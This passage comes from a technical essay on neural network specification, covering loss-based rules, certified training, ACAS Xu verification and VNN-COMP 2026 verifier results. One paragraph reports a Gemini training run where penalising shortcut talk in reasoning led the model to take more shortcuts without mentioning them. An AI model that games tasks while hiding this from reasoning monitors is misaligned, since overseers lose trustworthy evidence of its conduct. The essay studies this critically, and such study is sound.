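Networks have grown enormously since 2020, and most now start from a pretrained model, but these changes may not have eliminated the spread between copies. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, which reached 86.2 per cent accuracy. Two copies differed on 25 per cent of ObjectNet, compared with 51 per cent in the original experiment. The standard deviation fell from 2.4 points to 0.8 on pixelated photographs, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on photographs with altered contrast.

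These 30 copies, like the eye networks, shared one pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning, so comparing them may miss much of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared networks from 266 pretraining seeds, matched to within 0.005 on held-out loss. After fine-tuning, the networks still differed in how well they generalised, and in one set of runs the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variance. If the same holds for medical networks, which nobody has shown, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would greatly understate how much the results of the whole training procedure can vary.

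The same experiment suggests that finding a good seed and reusing it is unlikely to work. A pretraining seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, and the researchers combined the starting weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the others. The best seed had scored 0.41 for generalisation, but its starting weights averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other starting weights. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) likewise found no seed that did consistently better across language tasks.

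*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that extra capacity substantially reduces conflicting predictions between networks when it also makes them more accurate. Two networks that are both nearly always right have few opportunities to disagree. Once accuracy has stopped improving, extra capacity may slightly increase conflict. The reported reduction is least informative about the rare inputs that safety rules often cover, because overall accuracy can rise without improving on those inputs.

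Language models show a similar pattern. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion words or parts of words, using eight seeds. Scores on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the models differed only in their starting weights and saw the data in the same order. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is directly tied to its training loss, stayed relatively stable.

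*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the scores of models trained with different random seeds formed separate clusters. It attributes some jumps in ability that appear sudden as models grow to gradual changes in the distribution of scores across seeds. A larger model may therefore be more likely to have learned the intended behaviour, but a developer who trains it once still has to check whether it has.

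These models are small by the standards of 2026. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of 50 runs for such studies, and the largest model in it has 410 million weights. Retraining a leading model dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so it is mostly unknown how much chance affects the largest models. Teney and colleagues argue that making a model larger cannot supply knowledge about a task if that knowledge is missing from the data. They are right about information that is truly absent, but very large and varied data sets contain much that smaller ones lack.

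### Turning a rule into a loss

Ordinary training leaves some behaviour to chance, so developers can try to write the missing requirement into the training. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options on a scale. The scale runs from networks trained without any requirement, through networks penalised during training for violating one, to networks built so that they cannot violate one.

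*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build such a penalty from a rule's precondition and postcondition. One example is the ACAS Xu rule that 35 of 36 networks broke, under which "clear of conflict" must not be the worst-ranked advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower.

The input condition becomes a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. In this rule, the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second. The other inputs keep their full ranges.

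The condition on the output becomes a number that measures the violation. The worst-ranked advisory is the one with the highest score, so the rule requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than weak left, or weak right, or strong left, or strong right. A scheme called DL2 translates "$t$ is at most $t'$" into $\max(0, t - t')$, which is zero when the statement is true and grows with the size of the violation. Multiplying such terms expresses "or", because a product is zero as soon as one factor is zero. Ignoring exact ties, the penalty is

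$$V(x) = \prod_{a \,\ne\, \text{clear}} \max\big(0,\; y_{\text{clear}}(x) - y_a(x)\big),$$

where $y_a(x)$ is the score of advisory $a$. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.0024$. Once any of the four reaches 0.9, it is zero.

Training then alternates between a search and a correction. The search starts at random points in the box and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the penalty, bringing it back whenever it leaves the box. The correction adjusts the weights to lower

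$$\lambda\, \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + (1-\lambda) \max_{x' \in \text{box}} V(x'),$$

in which $\lambda$ sets the balance between the examples and the rule, and the worst input found by the search stands in for the true maximum.

#### A gliding drone

The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Flinkow and colleagues tested the method on a small network that steers a simulated gliding drone along a sloping line by moving the drone's centre of mass. One rule requires the network to pitch the nose down whenever the drone is far above the line. A network trained only on examples satisfied this rule on 97 per cent of random inputs but on only 34 per cent of inputs found by searching for violations. With the DL2 penalty, the figures rose to 100 and 98 per cent.

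Another rule requires the network to pitch up when the drone is just above the line, moving fast and already pitching down quickly. Ordinary training produced a network that broke this rule on every input tested. Training with the penalty raised compliance to 100 per cent on random inputs and 95 per cent under search, but the typical error on the original examples rose from about 3 to 10 per cent of the output's range. The first network may have learned to break the rule from examples that contradict it. If so, part of the extra error arises because the second network follows the rule where those examples do not.

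The improvement is large, but the researchers probably tested each network on only about 64 points, since every percentage in the drone results is a multiple of 1/64.

### Surviving an attack and having a proof

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with several logic-based losses and tested each classifier by search and by proof. An attack searched the neighbourhood of each test image for a violation. A verifier, a program that can prove a rule holds at every point in such a neighbourhood, then examined a random subset of the images for up to 30 seconds each.

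The table gives the percentages for three rules, averaged over five seeds. The clothing rule requires the correct label of a garment to score above every footwear label, and the correct label of a shoe to score above every garment label. The dice rule requires a network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces as visible. The digit rule requires the correct digit to keep the highest score. QLL is the new logic the paper proposes, and Gödel logic is an older one that works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

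| Rule | Training | Accuracy | No violation found by attack | Rule proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Examples only | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Clothing | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Clothing | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Dice | Examples only | 83.8 | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Dice | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Dice | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| Digits | Examples only | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
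| Digits | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Digits | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

With DL2, the attack found no violation of the clothing rule on 99.8 per cent of images, but the verifier proved the rule on only 31.0 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on another 36.6 per cent and found a violation on the rest, about a third. The gap was wider for the network trained on digits with Gödel logic, where the attack found a violation on about one image in twenty and the verifier found one on almost every image it examined.

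The attacks probably failed because they search by climbing the slope of the penalty. DL2's penalty is exactly zero wherever the rule holds, so a search starting from such a point has no slope to follow, even if a violation is nearby. Training uses the same kind of search and fails to find the same violations, so the attack score was not an independent check.

QLL avoids the flat region by letting the penalty fall below zero as the rule becomes more comfortably satisfied. It also replaces the sharp maximum that would express "both $a$ and $b$" by a smooth version,

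$$\frac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\big),$$

which approaches the larger of the two penalties as $p$ grows but always responds to both. On clothing this raised the proved share to 87.2 per cent at a cost of about two points of accuracy. On dice it reached only 14.7 per cent.

The results still depended on the random seed. The 46.0 per cent figure for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five seeds, so two runs with the same data and written rule can differ widely in how often the rule provably holds. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as demonstrations on small networks and do not fully explain why QLL does better.

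*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) sets out what a loss would need to stand in for a rule. It would have to be sound, so that a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the rule, and complete, so that a network that satisfies the rule has a low loss. Even if a loss met both conditions, training could miss violations of the rule, because it calculates the loss only at the points its search visits.

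### Certified training

Certified training closes that gap for some rules by replacing the search with a calculation that covers the whole neighbourhood. Researchers mostly use it for robustness properties, which say that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$,

$$\ell\big(f(x_{\text{found}}), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \ell\big(f(x'), y\big) \;\le\; U(x, y).$$

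The middle term is the true worst-case loss, which is usually too expensive to compute. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand term, the loss at the worst point found by a search. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) defines certified training as lowering an upper bound $U$ on the true worst-case loss instead. If the loss is cross-entropy and $U$ is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half at every point in the neighbourhood, so it predicts that label at all of them.

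According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the best recent methods build on interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each pixel and computes a range for each unit in the next layer. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b + 1$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The middle of the unit's range is $2(0.5) - 3(0.2) + 1 = 1.4$. Each input can deviate by at most 0.1 from its midpoint, so the output can deviate by at most $2(0.1) + 3(0.1) = 0.5$, and the range is 0.9 to 1.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower limit on how far the correct label's score exceeds each of the others, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes. Training then adjusts the weights to improve those worst-case margins.

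The ranges are safe but often too wide. If a later unit subtracts two quantities that always rise and fall together, the true difference may be zero, but the calculation treats them as unrelated and gives a wide range. Training must therefore favour weights that keep the ranges narrow, and a network restricted this way tends to classify less well.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained by current certified methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved its robustness property. A distance of 2/255 allows every colour value in the image to change by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each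 image.

| Allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the standard network has a proof for about two images in three, and each proof covers every possible change within the limit. This is a real achievement, because networks trained only on examples usually have few such proofs or none. But accuracy on unaltered photographs drops sharply. Ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent of them right, while at 8/255 the certified network misclassifies more than two in five.

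The wide network is more accurate than the standard one at 2/255 but has a lower certified accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of the wide network's images, some of which may be robust. If every undecided image were robust, certified accuracy would be about 75 per cent for the wide network and 73 for the standard one, so the table does not show which is more robust. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification is becoming an obstacle to better certified networks.

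Certified training can also help networks meet requirements that it does not encode. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that networks trained this way did better than ordinary ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. However, Flinkow and colleagues (2025) point to earlier work in which training for one kind of robustness did not secure another. Developers therefore have to measure these side benefits before relying on them.

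### Obeying a rule in the wrong way

A network can satisfy a rule completely without achieving the rule's purpose. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that forbids a network from labelling certain rotated images of handwritten digits as 9. A network trained with an existing logic-based loss followed the rule on every image, but it spread its probability over the other nine digits without settling on the right one. A verifier would correctly report that the network satisfies the rule, because the error is in the choice of rule, which is weaker than its author intended.

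A penalty can also change the evidence of a behaviour more than the behaviour itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

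### If specifications can be encoded after all

These experiments support a serious objection to the claim that training does not secure specifications. The objection is that the trouble with learned systems comes from developers too rarely stating what they want. Developers can write a rule into the loss, which sometimes brings large improvements, and they can also design the system so that its output must satisfy the rule. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) list network designs whose final layers guarantee that the output satisfies a constraint, and Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give every forbidden output a probability of zero. For ACAS Xu, a few lines of code after the network could make "strong right" the lowest score whenever the inputs fall within the strong-right rule's limits. The rule would then hold for every input, whatever the network had learned.

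The objection is largely right for rules that set exact limits on a few measured inputs, and developers who can build in such a rule should do so. It is much weaker for a rule about pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can yet write the condition the extra code would have to test. It also doesn't apply to requirements nobody thought of, where the outcome still depends on the data and the random seed.

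Even when a rule is written down, developers need a way to check whether the network obeys it. The clothing networks trained with DL2 had the rule in their loss and looked almost perfect under attack, but only the verifier showed how often they broke it. When a final layer enforces the rule, someone still has to check that layer, which is much easier than checking a whole network.

The rule itself also needs an independent check. Cordeiro and colleagues would like developers to write each specification once, in a single language that software translates for both training and verification. That would keep the two versions from differing, but any mistake in the specification would carry into both. For example, the strong-right rule begins at a distance of 250 feet. If it should have begun at 150, the training penalty and the proof would both leave out every encounter between those distances,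 so their agreement would not expose the mistake. A test might expose it if the test's author worked from the hazard and had never seen the formula.

Google's result is another reason to keep some checks out of training. The words in a model's reasoning had been useful evidence of shortcuts, but they became less useful once training penalised them. Held-out examples also lose value when developers use them to choose a network. A sound proof, however, remains valid even if developers trained the network specifically to pass it, because it covers every input in its region. Tests and monitors examine only some inputs or some signs of a behaviour, so developers who train against all of them need new ones to find out what the network does.

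## Mathematical proofs about a trained network

A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, an input for which it doesn't. A proof uses only the weights, the region and the condition, so it does not depend on the training data or the design. It still depends on the verifier and the condition, and both have caused problems.

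A verifier is sound if it never reports a false rule as proved. It is complete if it always proves or disproves a rule given enough time. A program that returned "unknown" for every rule would be sound, so a useful verifier also needs some degree of completeness.

### Bounding all the outputs at once

No program can run a network on infinitely many inputs, so verifiers calculate with whole ranges of values. A network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show how:

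$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

A ReLU is a unit that applies the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. All 300 hidden units in each ACAS Xu network are ReLUs. Suppose the rule is that $y$ must never exceed 1.5. A person can see that $y$ is the gap between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1 and the rule holds, but a verifier has to prove this mechanically.

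Interval bounds, which certified training also uses, are the simplest method. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ lie between $-1$ and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method neither proves the property nor finds a counterexample. The bound is loose because the method bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, although $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and $h_2$ reaches 1 only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

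Linear bounds keep it. They limit each unit by a straight-line function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The right-hand side is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $h_1$ is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the rule in one pass.

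The linear bound is still an approximation. When the two inputs are equal, $y$ is 0, but the bound allows it to be as large as 1. In a deep network, the slack in each layer's bounds widens the ranges for the next layer, and the final bound can be too loose to prove a rule that is true.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. In the small network, it can treat $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ as separate cases. In the first case, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The second case is symmetric, so even plain intervals are now enough to prove the rule.

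Repeating this splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for a case and splits it again if the bounds don't prove the rule. For a ReLU network, it usually splits on whether a unit's input is positive or negative, because the unit is linear on either side and adds no slack to the bounds. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network is linear within that case, and the verifier can check the rule exactly.

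A single split settled both units in the example because their inputs are always opposite. In general, each uncertain unit may need its own split, so $n$ units give up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. A verifier can instead cut the input ranges in half, but each input it cuts doubles the number of cases. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 cases. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving them all gives $2^{3072}$ cases.

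Better engineering can delay this growth but probably can't abolish it. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning a famous logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a condition on $a$, $b$ and $c$:

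$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (a + b + c)\big)$$

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the results for $m$ conditions can output $m$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. No one knows whether any method can be that fast, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size. This is the P versus NP problem.

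This describes the worst case. Bounds often settle most units without splitting, and how often they do largely determines which networks people can verify.

### Ten rules for 45 networks

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, handled the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two numbers, its input and its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU constraint. It then searches for a counterexample by repairing one violated constraint at a time. Only after repairing the same unit five times does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Values that satisfy every constraint describe a counterexample,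 and if every case ends in a contradiction, the rule holds.

This greatly reduced the amount of splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. Reluplex proved the strong-right rule in about 5.4 hours, after 58,914 splits. Katz and colleagues also gave five existing general-purpose solvers eight easier problems, with four hours for each problem. The best solver solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight.

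Katz and colleagues checked some of the ten rules on many networks and others on only one, for a total of 171 combinations of rule and network. Reluplex proved the rule in 130 combinations, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concern the rule against ranking "clear of conflict" worst, which people later decided to set aside.

The remaining counterexample was a real fault. When the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, and its output differed from that of the lookup table it was trained to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

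They could call this a fault because the table already specified the right advice for every situation. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that some planning components in road vehicles might also be specified well enough for Reluplex.

Verifiers have since become much faster. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, now includes all ten ACAS Xu rules in 186 combinations. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs settled all 186 in the 2026 competition, within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the rule held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The winner took about two seconds on many of them.

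### From single answers to whole flights

Each of the ten rules concerns one answer to one situation. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran asked whether the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter, in which the networks give new advice every second and each turn changes the next input. They assumed conditions that favor the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once. An encounter is unsafe if two aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet apart come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

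Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the unsafe situations into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading and previous advice, and calculated which situations one second earlier could have led to each cell. They added a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter a network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the networks on all the relevant ones. The search continues back in time until either no earlier situation remains, which shows that the cell is unreachable, or it reaches a situation where the two aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which shows that an unsafe encounter exists.

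The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns the aircraft back into it. In another, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from $-180$ to $+180$ degrees. The two angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is a likely cause.

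The local rules could hardly have prevented this. Reluplex had proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, within the ranges the rule covers. But a network can satisfy that rule by advising a turn in either direction, and the safe direction depends on where the aircraft will be several seconds later.

Bak and Tran used the method to prove, in 32 minutes, that the system with rounding is safe when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not apply to the networks without rounding. It also checks the separation only once a second, though they say they could extend it to continuous time.

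Simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. These batches averaged 0.07 unsafe encounters each, so at least 93 contained none. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 unsafe encounters, but these were concentrated at extreme speeds. The slowest intruder in these encounters flew at 927.6 feet per second, whereas the backward search found an unsafe encounter with an intruder flying at 390.1.

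The paper's title attributes the near-collisions to compressing the table into networks, a slightly stronger claim than the experiments support. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters only on the networks, and the original table might have failed in some of them too. They still showed that a system can be proved to satisfy many rules and yet steer into a near-collision, because nobody had proved the most important rule.

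### What verifiers could do in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition gives each program a network, a rule and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems that year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026.

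A score of 94 per cent overstates what verifiers can do with large networks, because 1,080 of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. Without them, the winner solved 91 per cent. The results also vary greatly between networks, as these figures for α,β-CROWN from Ladner and colleagues show:

| Network | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
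|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

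The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove rules about it. VGGNet-16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition, and the winner proved all 18 of its rules. But some of those rules let only one pixel change, which leaves no uncertainty to resolve in most of the network's units. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many weights, but they use operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the winner left 77 of their 200 rules undecided.

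The transformers have been simplified to make verification easier. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The most realistic network may be the one that predicts how long an aircraft component will last, which the aerospace company Collins proposed as an example for future avionics. Seven verifiers solved all 62 of its problems. One of its rules, which people would actually want, is that the predicted lifetime should move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes.

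The traffic-sign networks store most of their weights as $+1$ or $-1$ to save memory, and two of the three recognise over 95 per cent of German signs. The 45 rules allow every pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 steps. No program proved any of these rules, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them, so high accuracy clearly did not make the networks robust.

The shares in the table depend heavily on how people chose the problems. The transformer problems exclude images for which a search had already found a counterexample and images that a simple method could verify. An undecided result may only mean that the 100-second limit was too short. Running the verifier for longer would settle some of these problems, but when each split doubles the number of cases, an extra hour may make little further progress.

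### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, had 94 results that were either incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

In these counts, Ladner and colleagues combine two kinds of error with very different consequences. A program may report a violation but give a bad counterexample, and someone can catch this error by running the network on that input. A program may also declare a false rule proved, which nobody may notice until the system fails.

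The competition would also miss many false proofs. Its organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, looks for the extremes, and reports that a rule holds if those extremes satisfy it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of them as verified, 115 of them for ACAS Xu.

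Another program, ACT, came tenth overall but reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer rules, while the winner reported only 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but an unsound program could have achieved the same score because the known counterexamples had been removed from that set. The people who designed the problems warn that the problems may not expose unsound programs.

#### Planted answers

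One way to test a verifier is to give it problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to make mistakes at chosen points but to behave correctly and robustly almost everywhere else, so that ordinary searches don't find the mistakes. A verifier that claims to have proved that such a network always follows its rule must be wrong. The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

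The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type, and the winner made its only error on one of them. The team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed the set, so it was a less independent check on the winner than on the other programs. A second set turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Its author knew in advance which 50 had solutions. The winner got all 100 right, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that does no splitting, got 14 wrong.

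#### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something about a network slightly different from the one that runs. The proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1, gives 0.6. A network performs thousands or millions of such additions, and their order may vary between processors.

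Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated error and restarts from the original equations if it exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one program could prove a rule while another produced a counterexample that broke it only within the tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the input region. If the network's output breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't count it against programs that proved the rule. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on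 the software that runs the network.

A user can avoid most of this rounding problem by requiring a margin in the proof. In the small example, the proof shows that $y$ is at most 1 when the rule allows 1.5, and rounding errors of a millionth can't close that gap. A proof that one advisory beats another by an unstated amount doesn't give this protection on a different processor. Bak and Tran's approach has an advantage here because it runs the real network on each rounded input and needs no mathematical model of its layers, but it works only when there are few inputs.

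#### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. Verifiers could make their proofs checkable too by recording each step. For the small network, the record would list the two cases and the inequalities for each. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $y = x_1 - x_2$, and adding $x_1 \le 1$ to $-x_2 \le 0$ gives $y \le 1$. A checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It would not need the code that chooses the splits, so it could be much smaller than the verifier, and people would have to trust only the checker.

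Katz and colleagues suggested producing such proofs in 2017. Ladner and colleagues cite a growing body of research on them and call requiring them from every entrant a longer-term goal. Part of the difficulty is size, because a proof with a million splits must record a million cases.

Checkable proofs would also make it less important who wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with 3,108 problems solved, was written largely by Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it over two months, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, a better record than the winner's. That is good evidence that AI can write a capable verifier, but the tests would miss an error in any verifier, whether written by AI or by hand, if no other program exposed it.

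### Whether robustness supports a safety claim

In many of the competition's image problems, the task is to prove robustness. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such proofs contribute nothing to the case that a vehicle is safe. They "fail to see the claim" that this kind of robustness could support.

They argue that a robustness proof applies only to the neighbourhood of one image, and that nobody can list in advance all the images a camera will record. Even ten thousand proofs about test images may not cover the next image recorded on the road. Developers also usually choose the size of the neighbourhood for convenience rather than to match a known disturbance.

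Bloomfield and colleagues also object to how researchers measure distance. Two images can be the same mathematical distance from an original even though one looks identical to it and the other looks quite different. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but along every sharp edge it changes pixel values by far more than the usual limits allow. A robustness proof would therefore not cover one of the most common changes in a moving camera's view. They add that an attacker does not need invisible changes when covering a stop sign works just as well.

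This is largely right about photographs but less convincing for networks whose inputs are a few measurements. If an aircraft's sensors have a known maximum error, an engineer would want to claim that no error within that limit changes the network's advice, and a proof can support that claim. The objection about coverage remains, because the proof holds only around the points someone checked. Katz and colleagues describe a stronger property that covers all inputs at once. It compares two copies of a network and requires similar outputs whenever the inputs are similar. In 2017 they could prove it only for small networks.

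#### Modelling the changes that matter

Researchers have responded to such criticism by verifying other properties. One approach places a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. The generator turns a few numbers into an image, so a small range of numbers can represent a realistic family of images. In one set of problems from 2026, the generator slants handwritten digits, and six programs settled all 72 rules, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8.

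Another generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The rule requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance while four other numbers vary the surroundings. This is much closer to what a driver would care about. The winner proved 8 of the 21 rules, found counterexamples to 12 and left one undecided.

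Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so the generator in effect becomes part of the specification. If it never produces an image of low sun on a wet road, the proof doesn't cover that condition. A generator trained on fog or rain could extend the method to weather, but someone would have to show through testing that its fog resembled real fog closely enough.

Proofs can cover changes of viewpoint without a generator, though so far only very small ones. The MetaRoom problems use a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel changes when the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 rules and found counterexamples to 6. But typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a microsecond. The rules also let each pixel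 vary separately within its range, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

#### Stability and whole-system certificates

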